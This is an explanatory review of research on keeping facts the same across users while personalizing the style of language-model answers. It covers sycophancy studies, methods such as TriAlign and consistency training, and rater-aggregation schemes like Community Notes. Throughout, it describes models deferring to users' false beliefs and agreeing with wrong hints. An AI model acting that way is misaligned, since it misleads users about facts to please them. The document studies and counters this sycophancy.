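People might check a model's answers less carefully when it seems to know them, even if its answers are equally accurate for everyone. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for effects like this. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had a summary of a long survey the participant had filled in, another group's had summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third group's had no personal information.

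Participants rated the first two chatbots as considerably more personalized, but closeness to the chatbot grew at about the same rate in all three groups over the five days. So did the sense that it was competent and useful. Much of what might look like an effect of personalization came from using a chatbot every day.

On the last day, participants had to think of new uses for a household object. The chatbot offered suggestions, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Compared with the group whose chatbot had no personal information, the survey group accepted 0.17 more impossible suggestions on average and the memory group 0.12 more. Each difference has a standard error of 0.20, so neither is distinguishable from zero.

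After the first conversation, both personalized groups reported taking less of the chatbot's advice than the control group did. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off. The survey group's uptake then rose faster than the control group's, and the gap had narrowed by the fifth day.

None of the study's main research questions concerned the accuracy of the advice, and relationship advice rarely has a single correct answer. The impossible suggestions also differ from popular myths, which sound reasonable to the people who believe them. The memory group accepted 0.48 more of the plausible suggestions than the control group did, which may be more relevant. That comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of outcomes they examined, so it needs repeating with suggestions that are plausible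 but false.

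## Training objectives that hold facts fixed across users

A training process that varies style between users but keeps facts the same needs a way to distinguish style from facts. Raters' choices don't provide one, no matter how many a developer collects.

### Why comparisons can't separate taste from belief

Take a disputed claim, and suppose group g's reward for an answer y is

r_g(y) = taste_g(y) + w_g × b_g × c(y)

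Here c(y) is 1 if the answer asserts the claim and 0 if it denies it, b_g is how strongly the group believes the claim, and w_g is the weight the group puts on truth. For any number k, adding k × c(y) to the taste term and subtracting it from the belief term leaves every answer's reward, and therefore every predicted choice, unchanged.

Group B in the earlier example picked the false answer 70 per cent of the time, so its reward is 0.85 higher than the true answer's. The table shows three ways to split this 0.85 between taste and belief. The last column shows what would happen if the developer trained the policy on the taste term alone, with β at 0.5 and even starting odds.

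| Belief in the claim | Taste for the claim | Predicted choices of the false answer | False answers after training on taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 84% |
| −1.15 | 2.00 | 70% | 98% |

The first row describes people like Carla, who are sincerely mistaken, and the last describes people like Dan, who doubt the claim but enjoy the story. Both rows fit the data equally well but lead to very different policies. Removing a false belief doesn't create a preference for the truth, so even in the first row the policy gives the false answer half the time.

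More comparisons would give a better estimate of a rater's overall preference for an answer, but they wouldn't show how much of that preference comes from taste and how much from error. Pairs that make the same claim in different styles reveal a taste for brevity or warmth. But no pair can isolate a liking for the claim itself, such as a rater's pleasure at hearing their own view, because an answer can't prompt that liking without making the claim.

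*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) cites a proof that, with unlimited data and choices that follow a Bradley–Terry rule, comparisons completely determine the best policy. That policy maximizes the whole reward, including the parts that come from raters' mistakes. A developer who wants to satisfy only the raters' tastes needs something more, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists extra environments and invariance restrictions among the ways to narrow down a reward. A developer could add an environment by showing raters good evidence and asking them again, although someone would still have to decide which evidence is good. Seeing that evidence would change Carla's choices but hardly affect Dan's.

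### An answer key inside the reward

Nguyen and colleagues supply the missing information as an answer key. Their method, TriAlign, published in June 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to make truth invariance a training objective. They define the goal for a question with a correct answer y*. For any two social groups i and j, the model's answers must satisfy

Truth(a_i) = Truth(a_j) = y*

and each answer must also fit its own group's preferred style. If every answer is correct, all the answers agree, so the equality between groups adds nothing at the finish line. It matters along the way, because a model that is only partly accurate can spread its errors evenly or concentrate them on a few groups.

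TriAlign treats each group as an agent, which here means the same language model prompted to answer for a particular kind of user. The researchers defined 75 groups in 14 categories, including age, religion and politics. For each training question, eight agents answer. Another prompt has a language model compare the answers and tell each agent where it conflicts with the others, without giving it the answer key. The agents then try again, for up to four turns. Each answer earns

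correctness + λ_pref × style fit − λ_cons × |correctness − average correctness of the eight agents|

Correctness is 1 or 0, and the λs are weights that the developer chooses. A language model checks only the answer's final conclusion against the key, ignoring any faulty reasoning before it. Two answers that select different facts but reach the same conclusion, like the two descriptions of a cancer screening test, would earn the same score.

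The fairness term comes from Nash social welfare, a measure in economics that multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. TriAlign uses its logarithm, adding λ_NSW × log(R + ε) for each group, where R is the group's total reward and ε is a small constant. The logarithm gives more weight to improvements for worse-off groups. Raising one group's reward from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.29 to the logarithm, almost three times the 0.11 added by raising another's from 0.9 to 1.0.

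The model is trained to imitate the recorded answers, with more weight on high-scoring ones. The fairness term becomes a multiplier, (Q + ε) to the power λ_NSW/β, where Q is the reward expected from that turn onwards. The multiplier grows with Q, so groups that already receive good answers can gain more influence on training, which works against the term's purpose. Nguyen and colleagues assume that Q + ε is positive, as the multiplier requires, but the penalty can push a wrong answer's reward below zero.

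### When the penalty punishes a correct answer

The penalty applies to any departure from the average, so an agent can lose points for being right when the others are wrong. Suppose seven of eight agents are wrong. Leaving style aside, the eighth agent's reward is 0 if it is also wrong, because no agent departs from the average. If it is right, the average becomes 1/8 and its reward is 1 − 7λ_cons/8. Being right therefore gives a higher reward only if λ_cons is below 8/7, or about 1.14.

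More generally, if k of the other seven agents are right, an agent gains 1 − λ(7 − 2k)/8 by switching from a wrong answer to a right one.

| Other agents who are right | Gain with λ = 0.5 | Gain with λ = 1 | Gain with λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.13 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 7 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.31 |

The penalty pulls agents towards the majority, much as pooling does with raters. That helps when most agents are right and hurts when only one is.

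TriAlign's training instead ranks each recorded answer against the others from the same round. The lone correct answer receives a reward of 1 − 7λ/8 and each wrong one receives −λ/8, so the correct answer scores higher until λ reaches 4/3. Nguyen and colleagues report their learning rate and batch size but not the value of λ_cons, so it is unclear whether their training ever penalized a correct answer in this way. A one-sided penalty, applied only to answers below the average, would remove the problem, because an agent would then always gain at least 1 by being right.

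### What TriAlign improved

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,268 questions and tested it with implicit and explicit preferences. Prompts in both settings included a description of the user, and those in the explicit setting also included the style the user wanted. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, in percentage points.

| Test | Preferences | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Spread before | Spread after |
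|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition math) | Implicit | 47.7 | 51.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| AIME25 | Explicit | 32.8 | 46.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| StereoSet (stereotypes) | Implicit | 46.0 | 79.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| StereoSet | Explicit | 31.7 | 78.8 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Implicit | 76.7 | 80.5 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Explicit | 75.2 | 83.1 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Implicit | 67.2 | 79.8 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
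| TruthfulQA | Explicit | 73.0 | 85.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but some gains are smaller than they look. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 47.7 to 51.1 per cent means about one more problem solved per group.

The largest gains came on StereoSet, which measures whether a language model favors stereotyped sentences. Labelling one of its options "true" is more a judgement about fairness than a statement of fact. The training data included 500 StereoSet items, and ordinary fine-tuning on the best recorded answers alone raised accuracy from 46.0 to 66.8 per cent with implicit preferences. Much of the improvement may come from learning which options the test counts as correct.

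On MMLU-Pro with explicit preferences, the six other methods compared had smaller spreads in accuracy across groups (1.4 to 3.7 points) than TriAlign. But TriAlign's least accurate group scored 75.7 per cent, marginally better than the least accurate group under any other method. TriAlign's spread was larger because some of its groups did better, so the inequality is milder than the spread alone suggests.

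The fairness term and the consistency part mainly made accuracy more even across groups. On MMLU-Pro with implicit preferences, the full method had an accuracy of 80.5 per cent and a spread of 0.7 points across groups. Without the fairness term, accuracy was 78.6 per cent and the spread was 3.9 points. Without the consistency part, accuracy was 77.8 per cent and the spread was 4.5 points. Although there are doubts about the fairness term's multiplier, removing the term lowered the worst group's accuracy from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent.

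The tests used personas written by a language model instead of real users. GPT-4o guessed each persona's preferred style from its profile, then graded whether the answers matched that style. Ryan and colleagues had found that demographic details did little to predict real people's choices, so the style scores may measure agreement with GPT-4o's assumptions about groups such as elderly widows. The tests covered only six groups, divided by gender and social class, and left out political and religious groups, which are more likely to disagree about facts.

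A more basic gap is that TriAlign was not tested with rewards that favour a group's errors. Its style labels cover tone, structure, technical detail and the like, so they do little to favour falsehoods. Suppose a developer replaced the style score with a reward model fitted to group B's choices, with a weight of 1. That model would score the false answer 0.85 above the true one, and adding the correctness reward would put the true answer only 0.15 ahead. Ignoring the penalty, with β at 0.5 and even starting odds, group B would get the true answer 58 per cent of the time and group A 99.8 per cent. Raising group B's figure to 99 per cent would take a correctness reward of about 3.1.

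A trade-off between correctness and the personal reward has to be retuned whenever a group holds a stronger belief. It would be more robust to let the personal reward choose only among answers that have already passed a correctness check.

### Answering first and restyling afterwards

Another approach needs no training. The model first answers without seeing the profile, then rewrites its answer to suit the user. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested an early version called Refine, though it gave the model a persona to adopt instead of describing a user. Irrelevant details such as a name or a favorite color significantly affected accuracy on 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the detail. Refine reduced this effect only in models with at least 70 billion parameters. Across the nine models as a whole, it didn't help, and it made them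 less faithful to personas that should have mattered. The researchers suspect that the first answer anchors the rewrite.

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, applied the idea to users' preferences. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again with a relevant preference, such as a wish for concise answers. GPT-4.1 then got 5 per cent wrong and Mistral 7B 26 per cent. These figures overstate the net loss because they ignore questions that went from wrong to right, but they show that a harmless preference can reduce accuracy even without a false belief. A preference for brevity, for example, can make a model skip steps it needs to reach the answer.

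Okite and colleagues' two-step method, Pref-Aligner, uses one agent to answer and another to adapt the answer to the user's preference. They count an error whenever the final answer is wrong or ignores the preference. The error rate fell from 20.9 to 18.1 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, from 9.0 to 6.5 per cent for the 70-billion version, and from 26.1 to 18.9 per cent for Mixtral.

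Nguyen and colleagues' comparison is less favorable to two-step prompting. On AIME25, stating the user's preferred style lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 47.7 to 32.8 per cent. Two-step prompting restored it to 48.2 per cent, slightly above TriAlign's 46.7. But answers from two-step prompting matched the requested style only 18.0 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent for TriAlign and 69.1 per cent for the untrained model. On StereoSet, the match fell from 74.4 to 45.8 per cent.

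Two-step prompting usually kept accuracy steadier across groups. With explicit preferences, the spread on StereoSet fell from 5.6 points to 0.9, although it rose from 3.6 to 5.1 on the 30 AIME25 problems. The MMLU-Pro comparison is doubtful because, with implicit preferences, the published tables list exactly the same accuracy, worst-group score and three measures of spread for two-step prompting on MMLU-Pro as on TruthfulQA, which looks like a copying error.

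The large loss of style may be specific to a small model with this prompt, since Pref-Aligner reduced errors under a measure that counts ignored preferences as errors. The rewriting step can also damage an answer's factual content, for instance by cutting the warning from Ana's answer about sleeping pills.

### Making the user's opinion useless as a clue

A developer can instead change the training data so that following the user's opinion no longer helps the model answer correctly. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this with Google's Flan-PaLM models in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then had an invented professor agree or disagree with each claim at random. Always siding with the professor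 would give the right answer about half the time, so the model could do better only by judging the claim.

A model can learn to judge claims independently of a user's opinion only from claims it already understands. If it doesn't know whether a claim is true, the correct labels look random and it learns to guess. Wei and colleagues therefore removed every claim that a model got wrong when the prompt included no user opinion. Without this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically after training.

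After training with the filter, the larger models almost always rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, even when the user endorsed them. Before training, they had usually agreed with the user, although they rejected the same sums when the user gave no opinion. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and agreed with every false sum. On political and philosophical questions with no correct answer, the models repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10 per cent less often.

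Training data must balance right and wrong user opinions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems where the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. The model then confirmed wrong answers as well. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) applies the balanced design to reinforcement learning. Cues that could bias the model support right and wrong answers equally often, and the reward penalizes following a wrong cue but gives no bonus for agreeing with a right one. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on claims about what most people think also became better at resisting appeals to authority.

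The same idea would apply to a rater-conditioned reward model. A developer could add comparisons with known answers and label the true answer as the winner for every group, so that the group doesn't help predict which factual answer wins. If the developer added one such comparison for each real one in the example, the true answer's share of wins in group B's data would rise from 30 to 65 per cent. It is an open question whether the model would also learn to ignore the group when judging factual claims outside the added data.

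Consistency training does not use an answer key. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the developer asks a question with and without the user's stated view, and trains the model to answer both versions as it does when the view is absent. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a teacher that is given the plain question guides a student that is given the same question with the user's wrong suggestion added. Because both methods train for consistency, a model that gets the plain question wrong will learn to give every user the wrong answer.

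Consistency training can also make models less responsive to users who are right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four versions of the method. All four made the models less likely to follow a wrong hint, but correct hints lost about as much influence. The protection against wrong hints was much weaker when the hint came after the answer options instead of before the question, where it had been during training. When the hint came at the very end, two of the four versions removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. Varying the training target according to whether the hint was correct mostly weakened the protection without making it selective.

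This suggests that a personalized model could learn to ignore a profile at the top of the prompt but still follow a belief from that profile when the user mentions it later. It could also learn to ignore a nurse's correct account of a hospital shift.

### Correcting the model's internal state

Sun and colleagues also tried to correct the errors PFQABench exposed. Their method, factuality-preserving steering, changes the model's hidden state (the list of numbers one layer passes to the next) without changing its weights.

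The method first looks for the layer where the user's history most affects the model's answer. It compares the probability of the correct answer at each layer with and without the history, using both questions where the history caused an error and questions the model needed the history to answer. The chosen layers were all near the end of the network.

At that layer, a small classifier called a probe estimates p, the probability that the history is interfering with a factual answer. Sun and colleagues trained it on the same two kinds of question. They then tried three ways to use p:

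- Hard steering subtracts the history's whole effect when p passes a threshold, restoring the state the model would have had without the history.
- Soft steering adds γ × (p − 0.5) × s, where s points from the average state on personal questions to the average state on factual ones, and γ sets the strength.
- Mixed steering uses the soft version below the threshold and the hard version above it.

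The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| History supplied as | Steering | Personal questions right (%) | Factual questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | None | 35.6 | 8.8 |
| Retrieved passages | Soft | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| Retrieved passages | Hard | 25.6 | 80.8 |
| Retrieved passages | Mixed | 34.8 | 80.4 |
| Profile summary | None | 47.2 | 17.2 |
| Profile summary | Soft | 48.4 | 20.8 |
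| Profile summary | Hard | 37.6 | 80.8 |
| Profile summary | Mixed | 46.4 | 75.2 |

Nearly all the factual improvement came from removing the history's effect, and soft steering alone did little. Hard steering lowered scores on personal questions by about 10 points, but the mixed version recovered most of that loss. In effect, the successful versions withhold the profile inside the model when the probe indicates they should.

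The probe is therefore crucial. With retrieved passages, replacing the probe with a random one cut the average of the two scores from 57.6 to 31.0 per cent, while replacing the steering direction with a random one cut it only to 52.4. But PFQABench takes its personal questions from one dataset and its factual questions from others, so the probe could succeed by distinguishing questions about a user's past from trivia, without detecting any distortion of facts. The best thresholds also ranged from 0.05 to 0.69 across models and methods, so p can't be read as a reliable probability. A developer would need to retune the threshold for each system and have access to the model's internals.

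### Withholding the profile

*PersonaDual* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose whether to use the user's profile. The model begins each reply with a tag for either a general or a personalized mode. The researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of both modes. The general examples came from a stronger model that wasn't given the profile.

Reinforcement learning then taught the model when to use each mode. For every question and profile, the model generated the same number of answers in each mode. The two parts of its training signal simplify to an answer's own reward minus the average reward of the other mode. If the general mode is right 75 per cent of the time on a question and the personalized mode 50 per cent, a correct general answer scores 0.5 and a correct personalized one 0.25. Training therefore favors the general mode on such questions.

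PersonaDual answered 54.0 per cent of objective questions correctly when given a random, irrelevant profile, close to its 54.7 per cent with no profile. The original Qwen3 model scored 46.0 per cent with the same kind of profile. But most of that difference came from extra training in reasoning, since a version trained on objective questions without PersonaDual's two modes scored 52.7 per cent.

Learning when to switch modes worked better than giving instructions. With irrelevant profiles, a version that relied on a prompt chose the personalized mode for 62.0 per cent of objective questions, compared with 34.3 per cent for a version with a separate router.

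Profiles related to the question raised PersonaDual's accuracy to 57.5 per cent, so always withholding them could lower accuracy. But GPT-4o wrote these profiles after reading the question, and a profile of a historian who studies the relevant period may contain hints that a real profile wouldn't. Liu and colleagues also found that occupation words most influenced which mode the model chose. None of the profiles tested whether the model would use a user's mistaken beliefs.

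If a rater-conditioned reward model isn't given the rater's profile on factual questions, it falls back on the pooled reward. This can make answers equal across groups, but the pooled reward favors the true answer only if raters mostly pick it. The method also depends on recognizing which questions are factual. Suppose group B makes up 40 per cent of raters, and the system recognizes nine in ten factual questions but uses group B's own reward for the rest. Group B would then get the true answer 73 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent if the system recognized them all.

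### Recognizing a factual question

Each of these methods depends on someone or something to separate facts from taste.

| Method | What separates facts from taste | When |
|---|---|---|
| TriAlign | The developer chooses questions with an answer key | Training |
| Two-step prompting | The model must keep the facts while it rewrites the style | Use |
| Opinion-independent data | The developer chooses claims with known labels that the model understands | Training |
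| Consistency training | The developer chooses questions where the user's view should not matter | Training |
| Factuality-preserving steering | A probe decides from the hidden state | Use |
| PersonaDual | The model chooses a mode for each question | Use |

If the developer sorts training questions by whether the answer should depend on the user, the model still has to generalize to questions it wasn't trained on. A model that has learned to ignore users' opinions about film reviews and arithmetic may still defer to them about vaccines. A system that sorts questions during use can misclassify any of them. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes "baiting" questions that seem related to the user's profile but aren't about the user, and *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether a system can answer a general question without bringing in irrelevant preferences.

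Sorting whole questions into factual and personal ones also fails when a question is both. "How much of this drug should I take?" has a correct answer that depends on the user's age, weight and other medicines. A system that withholds the profile would get the dose wrong, and two-step prompting would start with a generic dose and then have to change it.

It would make more sense to keep a person's circumstances in the profile and leave out their beliefs, but some circumstances also indicate beliefs. A model needs to know that a parent has skipped a child's vaccines to advise them on which doses to catch up on. But KFF's poll suggests that such parents are more likely than others to believe that the measles vaccine causes autism, so the model can also use that detail to guess which answer about autism the parent would like.

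## Finding a truth signal when there is no answer key

TriAlign's correctness reward works only on questions whose answers the developer already has. Many disputed claims have no answer key, such as whether a city's car ban caused a fall in shop sales. A developer who wants to reward accuracy on these claims has to find evidence elsewhere. The easiest source is the raters themselves. The pattern of who disagrees with whom contains information that is lost in a simple vote.

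### Estimating each rater's errors

Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. Their model assumes that every question has a hidden correct answer and that every rater has a fixed pattern of errors. For true-or-false claims, the pattern is the chance that the rater calls a true claim true and the chance that the rater calls a false claim true. The developer starts out knowing neither the answers nor the error patterns, and estimates both by repeating two steps. The first step uses the current error patterns to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The second uses those probabilities to update each rater's error pattern.

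Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. One rater, who is right 90 per cent of the time, calls it true. Two others, who are each right 60 per cent of the time, call it false. The odds that it is true are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8, so the single rater outweighs the other two. The next step counts the claim as 0.8 of a mistake for each of the two who called it false.

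The weak point is the assumption, described in the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), that raters' responses are independent of one another once the correct answer is fixed. Raters who share a false belief break this assumption because they make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, group A picked the true answer 90 per cent of the time and group B 30 per cent. If group B makes up 70 per cent of a large pool of raters, and every claim is like this one, the false answers win 52 per cent of the votes. A procedure that starts from the majority vote would then settle on the false answers, rate group B as 70 per cent accurate and group A as 10 per cent accurate, and treat each vote from group A as evidence for the opposite answer.

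In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the method to preference training. For each pair of answers, they estimate whether the hidden "true preference" favours one answer, favours the other, or is a tie. They drop the ties and give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. On a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, the estimates raised the share of ties from 12 to 29 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on the remaining pairs beat a GPT-4 model in 38.3 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons, against 35.6 per cent with ordinary training.

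Those raters were judging helpfulness, which may have no single right verdict. If most raters like long answers, the method counts Ana's choices of short ones as errors. It suits judgements about whether a claim is true, but using it on ratings of whole answers removes raters' tastes along with their mistakes.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build the estimate into the reward model. All raters share one reward R, and each rater k has a trust value α_k that multiplies the gap between two options:

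P(k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k × (R(A) − R(B)))

Here σ converts a gap into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The method counts a rater's choices if their trust value is positive, ignores them as noise if it is near zero, and reverses them if it is negative. In simulations, the method found the right ranking in all 200 runs when three raters were reliable and one had opposite preferences, but never when one was reliable and three were opposed.

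This happens because reversing the sign of R and of every trust value in the formula leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the data can't show which side is right. Training ends up on the majority's side. Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on artificial raters and simulated control tasks, not on language models.

### Requiring support from both camps

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a different rule. Users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula that predicts user u's rating of note n:

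μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The number μ is an overall baseline, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. In the original version, a note needed an i_n of at least 0.40 to count as helpful.

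Suppose a camp of 80 raters has a viewpoint of +1 and a camp of 20 has a viewpoint of −1. Let μ be 0.4 and every rater's leniency be zero. The larger camp's average rating of a note is then 0.4 + i_n + f_n, and the smaller camp's is 0.4 + i_n − f_n. The note term, i_n, is therefore the midpoint between the two averages, minus 0.4, whatever the size of each camp.

| Note | Helpful to larger camp | Helpful to smaller camp | Helpful to all raters | Note term | Viewpoint factor |
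|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction both camps accept | 80% | 90% | 82% | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Correction only the larger camp accepts | 100% | 20% | 84% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Myth both camps believe | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A vote would rank the correction that only one camp accepts above the one that both accept. The algorithm reverses that order, but it gives its highest score to the myth that both camps believe.

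If only the larger camp rates a note, and everyone in it approves, the ratings determine the sum of the note term and the viewpoint factor (0.6) but not how to divide it. The split depends on a penalty on large values, which is five times as heavy on the note term. The note term therefore gets only 0.1 and the viewpoint factor gets 0.5, so unanimous approval from one camp isn't enough for a high note term.

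In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes the algorithm had scored highly were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. This is good evidence that the notes persuade people in both parties, but a false note could also persuade them.

### Learning a bias in order to discard it

Personalized reward models and Community Notes both estimate each rater's leanings, but the reward models reproduce them while Community Notes subtracts them. A developer could do both in one system by using Reward Basis Decomposition to score style with the shared and personal parts of the reward model together, and factual claims with the shared part alone.

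In the two-group example, the reward inferred from group A's choices is 2.20 higher for the true answer than for the other answer, while the reward inferred from group B's choices is 0.85 lower. Weighting the groups equally makes the shared reward favor the true answer by 0.67. With β at 0.5 and even starting odds, every user would get the true answer 79 per cent of the time, regardless of how many raters each group had. With pooling, that figure was 46 per cent when group B made up 70 per cent of raters.

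This works because group A favors the true answer more strongly than group B favors the false one. If A picked the true answer 70 per cent of the time and B picked it 10 per cent of the time, the shared reward would be 0.67 higher for the false answer.

The shared part also includes tastes that raters have in common, and Eldagla and colleagues found no detectable link between the shared part and factuality. A developer would get a cleaner signal by asking raters whether a single claim is accurate and keeping those judgements separate from their comparisons of whole answers.

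*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes a reward model for training models to write notes. It would predict how various types of user would rate a note, so that training could favor notes with broad support. The reward model would be conditioned on the rater, but used to find agreement instead of to tailor answers. The paper offers this as a research idea, not a tested method.

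Language models can already write notes that appeal to both sides. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test on X, found that raters across the political spectrum rated AI-written notes as helpful more often than human-written ones. Among centrist raters, the advantage was about 10 percentage points. Raters may have been responding to clearer writing as much as to accuracy, and training on their approval could widen the gap between clarity and accuracy.

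### True claims that one camp rejects

Requiring broad support can also hold back a true claim. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note two viewpoint factors instead of one. The first factor followed left-right politics, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

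They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5 per cent of the notes nearest the neutral point on the second factor, but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. Adding the second factor wouldn't have got them published, because their note terms were low in both versions of the model.

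A low shared score in a reward model can be mistaken for a sign that a claim is false. For example, an accurate correction about vaccines may score low because it relies on health agencies that some raters distrust. The score shows that the claim lacks broad support, but a developer needs other evidence to find out why.

Coordinated raters can fake agreement between camps. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimated that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7 per cent of lower-quality notes over the publication threshold. X has since added defences.

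Honest raters may also change their answers if the system rewards them for matching the outcome. In September 2022, Community Notes began tying contributors' right to write notes to how often their ratings agreed with the final result. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues found in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent. Raters who were already active shifted more than newcomers did, though new arrivals could explain part of the change.

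Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are predictable once the model has accounted for their viewpoint and leniency. This should reduce the pressure to conform, because consistent dissenters would keep their influence, but raters who are consistently wrong would keep theirs too.

### The surprisingly popular answer

None of these methods can correct a mistake that most people in every camp share. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, describe a different method that sometimes can. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

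One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outvoted. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore too high, and more people answer "no" than predicted.

Prelec and colleagues compare this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which the majority answers correctly. The table gives figures for two idealized crowds in which everyone reasons perfectly from the evidence they have.

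| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, so no method that uses only those could get both questions right. The predictions distinguish them.

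Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals and 14 per cent for general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues caution that if people's evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that best fits it may still be wrong.

The method can also fail on political subjects, because people may misjudge what the other side believes. Suppose 70 per cent of raters reject a vaccine myth, but on average people expect 80 per cent to reject it. The myth is then surprisingly popular, so the method would select it even though the majority is correct.

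The method may also add little when language models replace human raters. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapted it by calculating the predictions from how often different models' answers match. They proved that, in their setting, the adapted method gives the correct answer no larger a lead on average than a majority vote does. They attribute this to language models having less of the systematic bias that the method corrects in people.

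### A political lean from training on truth

A developer could instead train a reward model on facts that have an answer key and hope that it learns to recognize truth elsewhere. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found that such training can also give the model a political lean.

The researchers trained reward models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to score true statements above false ones. The four datasets covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions, and simple facts written by AI. They first removed the explicitly political content they found, which made up about 2 per cent of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic.

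Left-leaning statements received higher average rewards in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually larger in larger models. The gap was largest on labor unions, but right-leaning statements received higher rewards on taxes and the death penalty.

Style might explain the lean, since true statements and left-leaning ones may share turns of phrase. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that uses only runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the AI-written facts, but no clear match when trained on the other three datasets. Crude differences in wording are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, though this model could miss subtler differences, such as a formal or scientific tone.

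The lean could also come from the text the models were first trained on. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned about politicized issues at this stage. If that text tends to associate scientific language with left-leaning positions, teaching a model to favor scientific facts may also raise its scores for those positions.

The test statements may not be equally well supported. GPT-3.5 wrote them, and many contain factual claims. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market. If the left-leaning statements are better supported on average, an accurate reward model should score them higher. Finding out would require checking the pairs claim by claim. The study also didn't train the same models on a goal unrelated to truth, a comparison that would show whether truth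 training causes the lean.

Until researchers settle the cause, a developer can't assume that a reward model trained on uncontroversial facts will be neutral on disputed ones. If such a model were the shared part of a personalized system, any lean it had would affect every user in the same direction.

### Who decides which claims are settled

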